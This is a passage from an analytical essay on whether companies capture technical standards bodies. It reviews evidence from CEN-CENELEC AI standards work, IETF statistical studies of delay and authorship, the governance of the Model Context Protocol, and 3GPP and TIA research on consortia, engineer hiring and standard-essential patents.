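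The formal routes to taking part have strict eligibility rules. To become a liaison organisation, a group needed representatives in at least four of the countries with a CEN-CENELEC member. Fewer than a quarter of the workshop groups that answered, so at most two, met this condition. To qualify for an Annex III grant, a group needed mandates from organisations in two-thirds of EU member states, and none had them. The Commission also funds only one organisation for each type of interest, so a group concerned with privacy or education has no category of its own.

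Respondents cited lack of time more often than any other obstacle. Most were sure they could not spare the hours, and none was sure they could. There were so few answers that they are better read as individual accounts than as survey results, but they are consistent with Galvagna's estimate that an organisation would probably need more than one full-time expert to work actively on all the AI standards relevant to its mission.

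Irregular attendance makes it harder to influence a working group. Saint-Aubin said that participants have to start early, in the less important stages, to build the standing that counts later. According to Giovannini, consumer representatives in some national bodies missed meetings, lost their good standing under the rules and saw their contributions disregarded. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress found the jargon "a real barrier" and said that missing one meeting could leave a newcomer unsure what the group was discussing. A company with a standards department can send a substitute who knows the file, but a union official with a full diary may miss a meeting and lose the benefit of having attended the earlier ones.

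Those who do get in report meagre results. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in one footnote. ANEC worked on another for six years and changed one line. Filip said that industry experts are also lucky if one to three of their lines survive editing, so these results are less damning than they sound. Counting lines is also a bad measure of influence, because changing the single word "shall" to "should" turns a requirement into a recommendation.

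Giovannini's two detailed cases are more informative. In work on an international standard for the surface temperature of household appliances, ANEC brought evidence from burns specialists that existing limits were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them. She believes they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials, but Galvagna gives no manufacturer's account, so we have only an opponent's view of their motive. In the other case, representatives of five dominant European manufacturers made up most of the group that set the colour contrast for lift buttons, and they chose a level too low for people with poor sight. The Commission refused to cite the standard because it failed the accessibility requirements. This is much better evidence of a bad outcome, because the Commission had not lost the argument in the committee.

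Some industry interviewees described outsiders who did have an effect. Filip, who leads an international working group on trustworthy AI, credited Saint-Aubin with helping to shape its agenda. Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young, who chaired an IEEE group writing a standard on algorithmic bias, said that members without a computing background had prompted an annex on cultural differences and another on how legal systems treat bias. But both men were describing additions that involved no duty that would have cost a sponsor money.

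### Why companies go

Companies have reasons to attend besides winning clauses. Blind and Mangelsdorf (2016), in *Motives to standardize*, surveyed German manufacturers of electrical equipment and machinery. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers which tend to rise and fall together, and found five motives:

- pursuing the company's specific interests
- solving technical problems
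- gaining knowledge
- influencing regulation
- making access to markets easier

Firms in both industries had a particularly strong interest in using standards to keep regulation industry-friendly. This is unusually direct evidence of intent, the element of capture that Carpenter and Moss found hardest to prove. The companies reported this motive themselves, and a firm would not invent a wish to influence regulation to look good. But "industry-friendly" could mean a weaker duty, or the same duty in a form that an engineer can carry out. A motive that German machine builders reported a decade ago also may not apply to AI vendors, whose products and rules are both much newer.

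Small firms in the sample took part to learn from the other participants, as Blind and Mangelsdorf also report. If an engineer learns what rivals are planning and what regulators are likely to ask for, attending may be worth the cost even if the engineer changes nothing in the standard. An attendance list therefore overstates how many people came to change the standard.

Even so, *Explanatory factors for participation in formal standardization processes* (2006), another study of German companies, found that firm size significantly raises the probability of taking part. The table of costs alone would lead one to expect this, since a multinational can easily absorb €41,500, while for a firm of ten it is most of one employee's salary.

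Business customers, such as the bank that buys hiring software, could act as a check on vendors, but they attend standards committees less than their stakes suggest. Jakobs, writing about information technology, observes that all but the largest and most sophisticated corporate users would rather fix a problem locally, by adapting a product, than join a committee to prevent it. Manufacturers then filter their customers' wishes and pass them on. Consumers and small firms have even less say, which he attributes largely to a shortage of money and qualified people, often combined with not knowing what standards are worth. If AI follows the same pattern, the bank will ask its vendor for a fix and leave the vendor's engineer to write the testing clause.

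### Engineer or employee

It is harder to find out whether that engineer speaks for the vendor. Many bodies treat participants as individuals, and CEN-CENELEC's experts serve in a personal capacity. In *The Making of Standards*, Jakobs, Procter and Williams (2001) asked senior committee members in ISO, the IETF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, about their backgrounds and roles, and about what they felt influenced the final standard. In *Producing Standards for Communication Systems*, Jakobs (2000) asked similar questions of long-standing members of the committees that standardised e-mail.

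In his later paper, Jakobs quotes answers from a study of ISO and ITU working groups that he describes as "smallish". About one in three of the ISO respondents said that individuals hold the most power. Many respondents from both bodies thought that speaking up at meetings influenced technical decisions more than any other single factor. One wrote, "Unless you are at the meeting, your view is not taken into account", and ranked company interests next and technical merit last. Another thought that technical viability and the presenter's credibility mattered greatly, but added that a company with a product already in its laboratory is a formidable opponent.

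Even if individuals dominate standards writing, I doubt that this rules out their employers' influence, given what it costs to take part.

In these answers, the most important source of influence is being present at meetings, which employers pay for. An engineer whose company pays for every meeting can build a personal reputation that an equally able expert cannot afford to build with their own money.

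Jakobs found the same mixture of influences in the 802.11 committee, where he sent 16 open-ended questions to people who had played important roles. One respondent attributed influence equally to powerful companies, strong technical proposals, and active and respected company representatives. Another said that respected representatives "gravitate to organizations that support the standards effort". Even where the rules give the vote to individuals, able engineers tend to work for employers that support standards work, and a questionnaire can't separate the engineer's influence from the employer's.

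The IETF also treats participants as individuals. Corinne Cath-Speth's doctoral thesis, *Changing Minds and Machines* (2021), is a case study of human rights advocacy there. Galvagna cites it among the research showing that people contest standards for political and economic reasons as well as technical ones.

Divided loyalty is a sharper problem for people who run committees. Baron and Kanevskaia note that many board members and working group chairs have "dual allegiance", to the standards body and to someone else. When a convenor judges an objection to be minor, that objection may have come from a rival of the convenor's employer.

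Self-reports are good evidence of how many hours participants work, who pays for their travel and whether anyone gave them instructions, because participants know these things firsthand. When people from Huawei and from a trade union both say that a standard takes years, there is little reason to doubt them. Self-reports are less reliable on loyalty, partly because experts appointed in a personal capacity are not supposed to follow their employer's line, and those who say they do are admitting to a breach of the role.

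The expert may also be sincere and mistaken. The vendor's engineer who objects to a €2 million test may be right about its flaws, and she may be speaking without instructions. But she probably doesn't know whether she would have looked as hard for flaws in a test that cost her employer nothing. Jakobs argues that the workplace shapes what committee members think a technology is for and how people should use it. If so, an employer can get its views across without giving orders.

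Surveys and interviews also miss people. Most of the JTC 21 experts Galvagna could identify declined to be interviewed, and most national bodies did not answer her requests for referrals. Studies of senior or long-standing members leave out people whose funding ended early, who are best placed to describe how lacking a sponsor affects participation.

Studying people who change jobs avoids some of these problems. If an engineer moves from a vendor to a testing laboratory and starts to favour the tests she used to oppose, the new employer is a likely reason. That inference could be wrong, since people also choose employers whose views they share. But it relies on what she proposed and when, which bodies like the IETF record in public archives, rather than on what she says about her motives or independence.

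## Statistical studies of the internet's standards body

The IETF does most of its work in writing and in public, so it is unusually easy to study with statistics. Anyone may post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft. A working group debates it on an open mailing list and at three general meetings a year, while the authors post numbered revisions. If the group's chair finds rough consensus and a steering group of experienced participants agrees, the IETF publishes the text as an RFC (Request for Comments). The records date each step, and most authors state who employs them.

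*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) explains that people can take part in the IETF only if they accept a policy that makes the mailing lists and records public. According to Perkins (2024), a research team at Glasgow could download records on 38,400 people and 140,000 documents, and 2.5 million emails from 1,200 mailing lists.

McQuistin and colleagues know the employer of only about 80 per cent of RFC authors, and their study does not cover GitHub, a code-sharing site where some working groups now hold debates they used to hold by email. Authorship is also a loose measure of who wrote a text. In June 2026 participants were still discussing the IETF's draft guidelines, *Author Assignment* (2026), on whom to list as an author, editor or contributor. Perkins's team measures influence by how central a person is in the network of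 emails. This captures prominence, but a well-connected engineer may have no effect on the adopted text.

### More companies, slower standards

Twenty-one people came to the IETF's first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to Simcoe's 2006 chapter, *Delay and de jure standardization*. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 per cent in 2001, and standards took longer and longer to finish. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit from the commercial internet. The figures below come from the 2010 manuscript of that article.

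Simcoe starts from a bargaining model. As in the war of attrition, each firm backs its own design and can hold up agreement. But here the designs improve while the committee argues, so some delay is useful, and the firm with the best design can offer its rivals concessions, such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. Two quantities determine how long this takes:

- ω (omega) is the private benefit of winning, meaning what a firm gains when the committee picks its design over an equally good one.
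- γ (gamma) is the efficacy of concessions, from 0 to 1. At 1, a concession that costs the winner €1 is worth €1 to the loser. At 0 it is worth nothing.

In a simple version with two firms, if the committee adopts a design of quality x with a concession b, the winner gets x + ω − b and the loser gets x + γb. The committee adopts the design only if both firms get at least V, the value of continuing to the next round.

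Suppose waiting is worth €10 million to each firm (V), and the best design so far is worth €8 million to each, plus another €6 million (ω) to its sponsor. The firms should adopt it, because together they would get €22 million, against €20 million from waiting. But the other firm would get only €8 million, so it refuses unless the sponsor makes up the missing €2 million. If γ is 1, that costs the sponsor €2 million and leaves it with €12 million. If γ is 0.5, it costs €4 million and leaves the sponsor with €10 million, the same as waiting. If γ is 0.25, it would cost €8 million, so the sponsor also prefers to wait, and the argument continues.

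Holding V fixed, the committee in this example insists on a quality that exceeds the best cut-off for the two firms by

ω(1 − γ) / 2(1 + γ)

which is €1.8 million when γ is 0.25. The excess disappears if winning brings no private benefit or if concessions are as good as cash. Simcoe proves the same result for a committee of any size, without holding V fixed. He also derives three predictions. Delay should grow with ω, at least under certain conditions (patient members are one), it should shrink as γ rises, and ω should matter more where γ is low.

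Nobody can observe ω directly, so Simcoe uses what he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of organisations on a working group's mailing list with .com or .net email addresses in the year before it receives a draft. His proxy for a low γ is an author with a university or non-profit address. Such people usually work on only one or two standards, so they have little to trade, whereas a large vendor can cross-license patents or return a favour in another committee.

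Companies may be drawn to hard problems that would take a long time anyway, so a correlation between suits and delay would be weak evidence that suits cause delay. Simcoe therefore compares standards with RFCs outside the standards track, which the IETF publishes to share information or early experiments. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them as standards, so participants have less reason to fight over them. If more suits mean longer delays only for standards, conflict over the standard is the more likely cause.

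The data cover drafts that authors submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003. Of these, 2,601 drafts from 249 groups were revised at least once. The main estimate uses 773 standards and 393 other RFCs. Simcoe's alternative estimates test how much the result depends on the method.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point of suits (approximate 95% range) | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
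|---|---|---|
| Standards against other RFCs | 7.8 (4 to 12) | 234 |
| Same, using only RFCs with similar characteristics | 6.8 (3 to 11) | 204 |
| Same, comparing RFCs within one working group | 5.4 (1 to 10) | 162 |
| Standards against other RFCs, correcting for the choice of track | 12.3 (1 to 24) | 369 |
| Standards alone | 4.2 (1 to 7) | 126 |

The correction for track accounts for authors who meet fierce resistance and settle for an RFC outside the standards track. One proposal went through 48 revisions as a standard before the IETF published it for information only. Simcoe estimated which track the authors had originally intended by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version.

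His main estimate, in the first row, implies that the rise of about 30 points in private-sector participation added roughly eight months to a typical standard. That is a large effect, since the average standard took 774 days. But 3.3 of the 7.8 days come from the comparison group of RFCs, which came out faster in working groups with more companies. One reading is that companies bring staff and money that speed up routine work, but conflict over standards more than cancels the benefit. For readers who doubt that the two kinds of document are comparable, the last row is more relevant and implies a delay of about four months.

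Much of the slowdown also had causes other than fights over standards. Delays grew by 49 days a year for standards and 31 days a year for the other RFCs, so nearly two-thirds of the trend was common to both. A growing workload or slower reviewers could explain that shared part.

The extra delay was larger for standards near the top of the internet's layers, where companies were building new products such as instant messaging, than for the older protocols underneath. This difference supports Simcoe's account. In one of his models, the extra delay also rose from zero for drafts from 1993 and 1994 to 12 days per point for the latest drafts. A group's stock of relevant patents mattered much less, and its effect on the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

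Drafts with an academic or non-profit author took longer still. In the main estimate, having such an author widened the gap between standards and other RFCs by 156 days, and Simcoe summarises the range as three to six months. This result is less robust than the one for suits, because the estimate falls to 92 days within working groups and is no longer statistically significant. Simcoe interprets the delay as a sign that these authors are less able, or less willing, to make concessions. They may also propose less conventional ideas, or revise more slowly because nobody pays them to answer comments. If lack of funding is the reason, having no sponsor continues to disadvantage outsiders after they join.

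The main alternative explanation for the suit effect is technical difficulty. Simcoe's comparison accounts for this only if difficulty slows both kinds of RFC equally. But a commercially important standard might need more careful testing than an information note from the same group, and comparing documents within a group would not remove that difference.

Later data suggest that commercialisation can't be the only reason standards take longer to produce. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. At 7.8 days per percentage point, the private sector's share would have had to rise by 90 points to account for those 701 extra days, but it started above 80 per cent. The documents did not get longer. They contained more references to earlier standards and, until about 2010, more formal requirements, but neither measure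 tracked delay closely. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that the amount of discussion may have grown. In 2000, 5.5 per cent of authors exchanged emails with more than 25 people in a year, and by 2015 almost a quarter did. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025) models standards development as experimentation, in which some of the time is spent finding out whether an idea works.

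These figures measure delay, not whose text was adopted. A standard that took eight extra months may have ended up with Cisco's wording, a rival's, or a university engineer's original proposal. The extra time may also have improved it. In an earlier draft of his article, Simcoe found that slower standards attracted more citations, though important standards may attract both more arguments and more citations. Huitema (2021) makes the related point in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* that a standards body could be quick by approving every draft without scrutiny.

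Delay is therefore a poor test for capture. Simcoe assumes a committee of roughly equal members and notes that a much stronger member would presumably get its way quickly. A working group could look efficient in his data because one company dominated it, or because all its members wanted the same cheap rule. He does show that companies care enough about the IETF's endorsement to fight over it, even though IETF standards are voluntary. A presumption of conformity would give them a stronger reason to fight.

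### Removing an author's name

Studying status requires separating the effect of a famous name from the quality of the famous person's work. A clerical habit at the IETF happened to do this. Staff announced each new draft in an email with its title, authors and abstract. From 1999, when submissions piled up before a meeting, staff sometimes shortened the list of authors with "et al". Readers could still find the missing names on the front page of the draft itself.

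In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) used drafts from 2000 to 2003 with two to five authors. They counted an author as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group. Drafts with hidden names might be published less often whoever wrote them, because the pre-meeting rush produced less polished drafts. They therefore compared the drop in publication rates for chairs with the drop for other authors.

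Their main sample has 3,719 drafts that individuals submitted on their own initiative. The estimates give these publication rates:

| | A chair among the authors | No chair among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Names shown | 15.5% | 5.5% |
| Names missing (for drafts with a chair, the chair's name) | 3.9% | 0.5% |

A chair's draft had a 10-point advantage when the names were visible and a 3.4-point advantage when the announcement omitted the chair's name. Two-thirds of the benefit of having a chair as an author therefore came from readers seeing the name. In the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), the upper estimate of that share is three-quarters.

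That is a remarkable effect for a small omission in an email, but it rests on a difference of about eight documents. Only 127 of the individual drafts had a chair whose name was missing. At a publication rate of 3.9 per cent, about five of them became RFCs, whereas about 13 would have been expected to without the signalling effect.

A chair's name probably helped a draft by drawing attention to it. The IETF received about 80 new or revised documents a week, averaging 23 pages each, and nobody could read all 1,800 pages on top of a job. Drafts whose announcements omitted a chair's name came up on fewer mailing lists. Hiding the name made no difference among the 1,326 drafts that working groups had already taken on, which people would read anyway. Those drafts had a 47 per cent chance of publication and included everything that could become a standard. A known name therefore helped an idea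 get onto the agenda, but there is no sign that it helped the text through the final stages.

Readers may also have been right to treat the name as a sign of quality. When Simcoe and Waguespack added authors' past publications to the analysis, the effect of hiding a chair's name vanished, while hiding the name of an author with many RFCs still lowered a draft's chances. Readers may therefore have been responding to an author's track record rather than to the author being a chair. Later RFCs also cited chairs' RFCs more often than other people's, and patents cited them about equally often, whereas favouritism should have made chairs' published RFCs worse. Citations in academic articles were weak evidence of some favouritism. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that the names carried information about quality.

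This study of individual reputation is the nearest thing to an experiment in the literature on the IETF. The announcements named authors without their employers, so the results don't show whether "Cisco" in an email has the same effect as a respected engineer's name. They do show that a respected name draws attention in a crowded committee. Reputations come from years of drafts and meetings, so an employer that pays for those years also gains attention for its engineer's later proposals, even if it never tells the engineer what to propose.

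### Who rises, and what small companies gain

Working group chairs have some power over the outcome because they judge rough consensus. A group puts forward a candidate for chair, and one of the IETF's area directors approves the choice. *Brokerage, Boundary Spanning, and Leadership in Open Innovation Communities* (Fleming and Waguespack, 2007) studied careers in the IETF from 1986 to 2002 to find out who becomes a leader. Strong technical contributions came first, which fits the engineers' view of themselves. After that, it helped to connect people who otherwise had little contact (brokerage) or to work across several technical areas (boundary spanning).

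Others tended not to trust brokers, but brokers could overcome this by meeting people in person. Money may therefore affect who becomes a chair, since somebody has to pay for the trips. But a company that wants its engineer to become a chair may both pay for the trips and free up time for technical work, so the travel may be a sign of the employer's commitment rather than a cause of the promotion. People whom colleagues already see as future leaders also have more reason to attend.

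In Simcoe's data, 42 per cent of working group drafts had an author who had chaired a group. That is natural in a community that promotes its best contributors, but it means that many of the people who judge consensus also have employers and proposals of their own.

Small companies gain from taking part even if they win no arguments. Waguespack and Fleming studied American information technology start-ups in *Private Benefit from Public Good?* (2005) because there was little research on how firms should take part in open standards work. According to Simcoe's summary, their 2009 article *Scanning the Commons?* found that start-ups that participated in the IETF were more likely to have a "liquidity event", in which investors can cash out, typically through a sale of the company or a stock market listing.

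This is a correlation in a sample of start-ups, and it may reflect selection. A start-up with good engineers and rich backers can afford to send people to meetings and is also more likely to find a buyer. If the benefit is real, it could come from learning where the technology is going, which small German firms also gave as a reason for taking part, or from meeting future customers and acquirers. A start-up could gain in either way without changing the text of a standard.

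### How concentrated authorship has become

Universities were still prominent in the IETF in the early 1990s. According to Simcoe, the network equipment maker Cisco submitted the most drafts between 1992 and 1994, with 94, and Carnegie Mellon University came second with 51. Between 2001 and 2004 the top five were all companies, and Cisco submitted 962 drafts. From 1992 to 2004 Cisco submitted 1,787, almost as many as Nortel, Microsoft and Nokia combined.

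McQuistin and colleagues counted RFC authors by employer up to 2020. The ten largest affiliations accounted for 25.6 per cent of authors in 2001 and 35.4 per cent in 2020. Cisco was the largest throughout, with about 12 per cent in 2020. The share from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, began rising in 2005, peaked at 9.7 per cent in 2018 and was 7.1 per cent in 2020. Google first appeared in 2006 and reached 3.8 per cent. By 2020, Microsoft and Nokia had each fallen well below their peaks of between 3 and 4 per cent.

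A market whose ten largest sellers held 35 per cent would not count as highly concentrated. Several of the biggest employers also compete to sell network equipment, so they have reasons to check one another. About 30 per cent of each year's authors had never written an RFC before, and universities' share grew from 8.1 per cent in 2001 to 13.6 per cent in 2020. These figures don't fit the idea that companies simply push everyone else out.

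But totals for the whole IETF can hide what happens in one group. The median working group in Simcoe's data considered only seven drafts, so three engineers from the same company could write much of its output without noticeably changing the overall figures. The totals also leave out people who have no employer or client to pay them. McQuistin and colleagues could identify only 2 per cent of authors in 2020 as consultants, and even consultants may have paying clients. Africa and South America each supplied about 0.5 per cent of authors.

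*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that the most active tenth of individual contributors accounted for 32 to 42 per cent of RFC drafts between 2010 and 2019. It also discusses the allegation that companies have captured the IETF through employees who formally take part as individuals. The authorship data can't confirm or refute this, because they don't show how a company's authors influenced the text.

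### Sponsors who go elsewhere

Companies unhappy with the IETF's pace or openness have alternatives. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, first tried to standardise it at the IETF. Simcoe recounts in *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet* (2013) that he became frustrated with having to answer every possible technical objection. In 1994 he founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which has a more centralised structure and approves its members, typically invited experts or engineers from companies that pay dues. According to earlier research reviewed in *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025), corporations remain the dominant actors there.

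The best-known standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software, was also developed outside the IETF. Anthropic released this standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 as a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. OpenAI began supporting it in March 2025. That December, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

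Bucknall and colleagues conclude that a small number of people and companies currently make the decisions about AI agent protocols, even though anyone can propose changes to MCP, one such protocol, and nobody has to use it. The IETF has formal ways to hold even its top leaders to account, though people dispute how open it is in practice. Agent protocols could be less secure if the few who make decisions about them underrate security. The early internet's designers trusted their users and left security until later. Bucknall and colleagues expect agent protocols to accumulate similar problems unless developers prioritize security now, and these problems become harder to fix as more people adopt the protocols.

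McQuistin and colleagues' counts end in 2020, four years before MCP appeared, so they don't measure who writes agent protocols. They probably understate how much employers matter for those protocols. At the IETF, a company has to bring its proposal to an existing working group or persuade the steering group to approve a new one. With MCP, one company wrote the first version, gathered users for it, and then helped set up the body that governs it.

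## Statistical studies of telecom standards committees

In mobile telecoms, a company can earn royalties from every phone maker once a committee adopts its patented technology. Researchers can therefore use patents, as well as drafts and attendance lists, to trace who gains from a standard.

### From work item to royalty

A company that wants its technology in a 3GPP specification first needs a work item, which defines a piece of new work. According to 3GPP (2024), member companies initiate these items, and the groups rank them and allocate meeting time. Any member may contribute to any item.

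Companies can win or lose much of the argument at this stage. UKTIN's *3GPP SA Meeting, Madrid* reports that members often settle their conflicts in the wording of an item's scope. For instance, "save power in idle phones" leaves room for several designs, while "save power by grouping idle phones" favours whoever has worked on grouping. Meeting time is also scarce, and delegates in Madrid argued mainly about how many items the groups could finish before work on 6G began.

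Once an item exists, companies submit papers proposing text, which delegates discuss at meetings and by email. RCR Wireless' *Linking 3GPP activities to influence and patents* describes the typical finished specification as a patchwork of hundreds of smaller contributions. Even after a group freezes a specification, companies can file change requests, which may correct a spelling mistake or alter something critical.

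Adoption is worth money because of standard-essential patents, which cover inventions that anyone building to the standard must use. *Social Capital for Hire* (Dokko and Rosenkopf, 2010) reports that handset makers have paid Qualcomm billions of dollars in royalties since 1993, when an American committee adopted its CDMA radio technology. In an invented example, if a patent earns €0.20 on each phone and licensed makers sell 200 million phones a year, the royalties come to €40 million a year. A committee seat costing €100,000 then pays for itself with one year's expected royalties if it raises the chance of adoption by a quarter of a percentage point.

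Patents mattered less in telecoms before GSM, the European digital standard of the early 1990s. Leiponen (2005) recounts in *Clubs and Standards* that companies used to license essential patents free or cheaply under gentlemen's agreements. Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, whose study Leiponen summarises, argue that Motorola and four European partners used Motorola's patents to keep Japanese equipment makers out of the European market.

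Companies also fight over standards for reasons unrelated to royalties. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out that a firm may want to protect products already in use, or to delay a standard that a rival is better prepared to build. Ember, a networking start-up, allegedly joined several standards bodies to stop new standards from covering its core technology.

### Contests between rival technologies

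In 1990 Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu published one of the first quantitative studies of how committees choose between technologies, based on a survey of practitioners. According to Leiponen's summary, they found that a technology was more likely to be chosen if large firms sponsored it and if those firms submitted many technical contributions. The market power of the technology's buyers also mattered. Neither technical superiority nor an installed base (products already in use) had a significant effect.

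Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023) read this as indirect evidence that committees do not choose on quality alone. But a non-significant result doesn't mean quality was irrelevant. Technical superiority is hard to measure, especially by asking practitioners who may have backed one of the designs. A poor design may also never attract a sponsor.

The number of contributions is also hard to interpret. A company may write more papers because it has more staff or because it knows its technology is worth the effort. Large firms may also sponsor technologies they already expect the committee to adopt.

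A large firm can meet little open resistance without having overruled anyone. Leiponen, drawing on earlier work by Schmidt and Werle, notes that technical uncertainty can leave firms without a clear preference for long periods. Many of them care more about getting a workable standard than about whose it is. A company with a definite plan and the staff to write it up may then prevail because no one else has a plan.

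The finding about buyers is more encouraging for AI standards because it suggests that a large customer can restrain vendors. But a bank that buys hiring software would have to use that power in the committee, and Jakobs found that most corporate users don't take part in standards committees.

### Alliances outside the committee

Companies can line up support before a meeting. Some 3GPP members have joined dozens of consortia, which are industry groups that develop or promote particular technologies outside the formal standards body. Leiponen describes how consortium members can agree on a proposal, negotiate its difficult points and bring it to 3GPP nearly finished. This can speed up the committee's work, but the proposal may then be too far advanced for a small firm to reopen.

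The 2005 study compared 3GPP members at a single stage. Firms with dense connections to other members through outside groups were more influential inside 3GPP, even after Leiponen allowed for size, patents, industry and private alliances. She warns that such a comparison can't show causality. Successful firms may simply receive more invitations. Committee work may also create alliances. Rosenkopf, Metiu and George examined this possibility in 2001 with attendance data from an American telecoms body, according to the literature review in *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015).

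*Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen 2008) followed firms over time and used two events that changed their connections, a consortium merger and the entry of Asian firms. A merger gives a firm contacts it did not seek out individually, so if the firm then contributes more to 3GPP, its earlier success is a less likely explanation. Leiponen found that taking part in consortia increased firms' contributions to new specifications, and that the connections they made there helped them request changes to specifications in progress. The working paper behind the article describes an advantage that builds on itself, because consortia help a firm contribute, and a firm that has become central in the committees can then shape the result further through change requests.

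This is better evidence of cause than the 2005 comparison, but neither event is a perfect experiment. Consortia may merge because interest in their technology is already growing, which would also increase contributions. The Asian entrants had their own engineers and markets as well as new connections. The attendance data cover only 2000 to 2003, and a firm that submits more papers does not necessarily win more arguments.

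Consortia also seem to affect what companies invent. Delcamp and Leiponen's *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (2012) studied membership of 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005 and found that firms connected through technical consortia were more likely to cite each other's standard-essential patents. This suggests members coordinated their research as well as their committee papers.

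Leiponen recommends keeping consortia open and their fees affordable for small firms. Consortium membership adds to an outsider's cost of participating, and an outsider whose grant covers only the formal committee joins after the main allies have already agreed.

### Engineers who change employer

If an engineer's influence rests on personal contacts, a company may be able to gain that influence by hiring the engineer. Dokko and Rosenkopf tested this with rosters from 1991 to 2000 from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), whose committees wrote mobile standards for the United States. In that period, 2,187 people attended 936 meetings. The main analysis covers 186 firms and leaves out government agencies, consultancies and universities, which attended only sporadically.

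Each TIA member had one vote however many people it sent, so extra votes can't explain any benefit from hiring. Dokko and Rosenkopf measured how often a firm's representatives sat in meetings with those of other firms, on a scale where the best-connected firm each year scores 100. They scored individuals similarly. In 1995, AT&T scored 100, and its individual representatives scored between 4.2 and 44.6.

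They found 301 moves between firms in the sample. In half of them, the same person signed the roster for a new employer, and in the rest a former attendee filed a patent for another firm. They then used two counts as measures of influence:

- formal projects that contained a firm's patented technology, from 1996 to 2000
- new projects whose document editor worked for the firm, from 1998 to 2000

An extra 20 points of connections among new hires, about one standard deviation, was associated with roughly 50 per cent more patent-bearing projects the following year and a similar increase in editorships. These percentages are converted from small, rounded coefficients with wide uncertainty, so the true effect could be close to zero or more than a doubling. The average firm had only one patent-bearing project every six years, so 50 per cent more would mean one every four. Firms that already sent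 several people to each meeting gained less from a new hire.

The newcomers' expertise does not obviously explain the gain. Dokko and Rosenkopf controlled for the number of patents each newcomer had, which had no significant effect on influence. But patents are a crude measure of expertise, since only 31 per cent of attendees appeared on any patent application. An engineer may also know which compromise three rivals would accept, which comes partly from skill and partly from knowing the people involved.

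Dokko and Rosenkopf argue that hiring helps a firm by making it better connected, because the direct effect of hiring shrinks once they account for the firm's own score. Their coefficients support this only in part. The 20 extra points raised the firm's own score by about 1.2 points, which by itself would mean around 4 per cent more patent-bearing projects. Most of the gain seems to come from something other than the firm's better connections, though the comparison is rough because the two steps use different statistical models.

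The link between hiring and influence could come from the employer's own plans. A company about to promote a new technology may hire a well-connected engineer, apply for patents and write more proposals at the same time. One committee member who had recently changed employers told Dokko and Rosenkopf that his new employer knew he had the technical knowledge and connections to get favourable standards through. His account supports the idea that companies hire for influence, but it also means they hire when they have something to win.

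The model of firms' connections compares each firm with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between strong and weak firms. The models of patents and editorships do not fully remove these differences, so part of the effect may arise because strong firms both attract connected engineers and succeed. An event that changed people's employer without a hiring decision would be a better test. AT&T's spin-off of Lucent in 1996 was such an event, but Dokko and Rosenkopf excluded the affected observations from their main results because it was so large. When they included these observations and those from a big merger, the effects of job moves were smaller but had the same direction.

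Business ties may also give firms influence. A handset maker may give way to a network operator because it hopes to sell phones through that operator, as Weiss and Sirbu's finding about buyers would suggest. Dokko and Rosenkopf found no separate effect of being a service provider, though their test could not detect the influence of individual contracts. Size helped sponsors in Weiss and Sirbu's study, but here, among otherwise similar firms, those with twice the workforce had about 17 per cent fewer patent-bearing projects. Specialist technology firms may account for that. Size had no significant effect on editorships.

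The old employer did not lose a matching amount of influence. In the simpler models, departures had no significant effect on either measure of influence, and the more detailed models gave conflicting results. A firm that loses one engineer may have others who know the same people, and the person who left may remain a friendly contact at a rival. Editorships are an exception, because at the TIA an editor who changed employer kept the post. Of the people who moved, 6.3 per cent were editors, compared with 2.7 per cent of those who stayed.

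This evidence suggests that engineers largely keep their contacts when they change firms, and that their current employer benefits from them. One representative reported often hearing in private negotiations that a position was "just what the company that pays my salary tells me to do". Colleagues who hear this can keep trusting the engineer while dealing with the employer's demands, which may make the engineer a more effective advocate for a position he doesn't hold. However, the study covers only moves between firms, so it doesn't show how much influence an engineer keeps after losing a sponsor altogether.

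### Inventors at the meetings

A patent names its inventors and has a filing date, so researchers can match patents to attendance lists. *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* (Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, 2011) compared patents that companies claimed as essential to W-CDMA, a third-generation mobile standard, with randomly chosen patents from the same period and technology classes. According to Fiedler and colleagues' summary, the significance of the invention and the owner's involvement in standardisation both helped explain whether a patent was claimed as essential, and involvement was the stronger factor.

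Participating companies may have steered the standard towards their patents. They may also have worked out what the committee was likely to adopt and filed patents to cover it. Layne-Farrar (2008) quotes a 2006 warning by Bekkers and West about this second practice, in which a company makes money from attending without changing the text of the standard. Participants may also be quicker to declare their patents essential, since companies make these declarations themselves.

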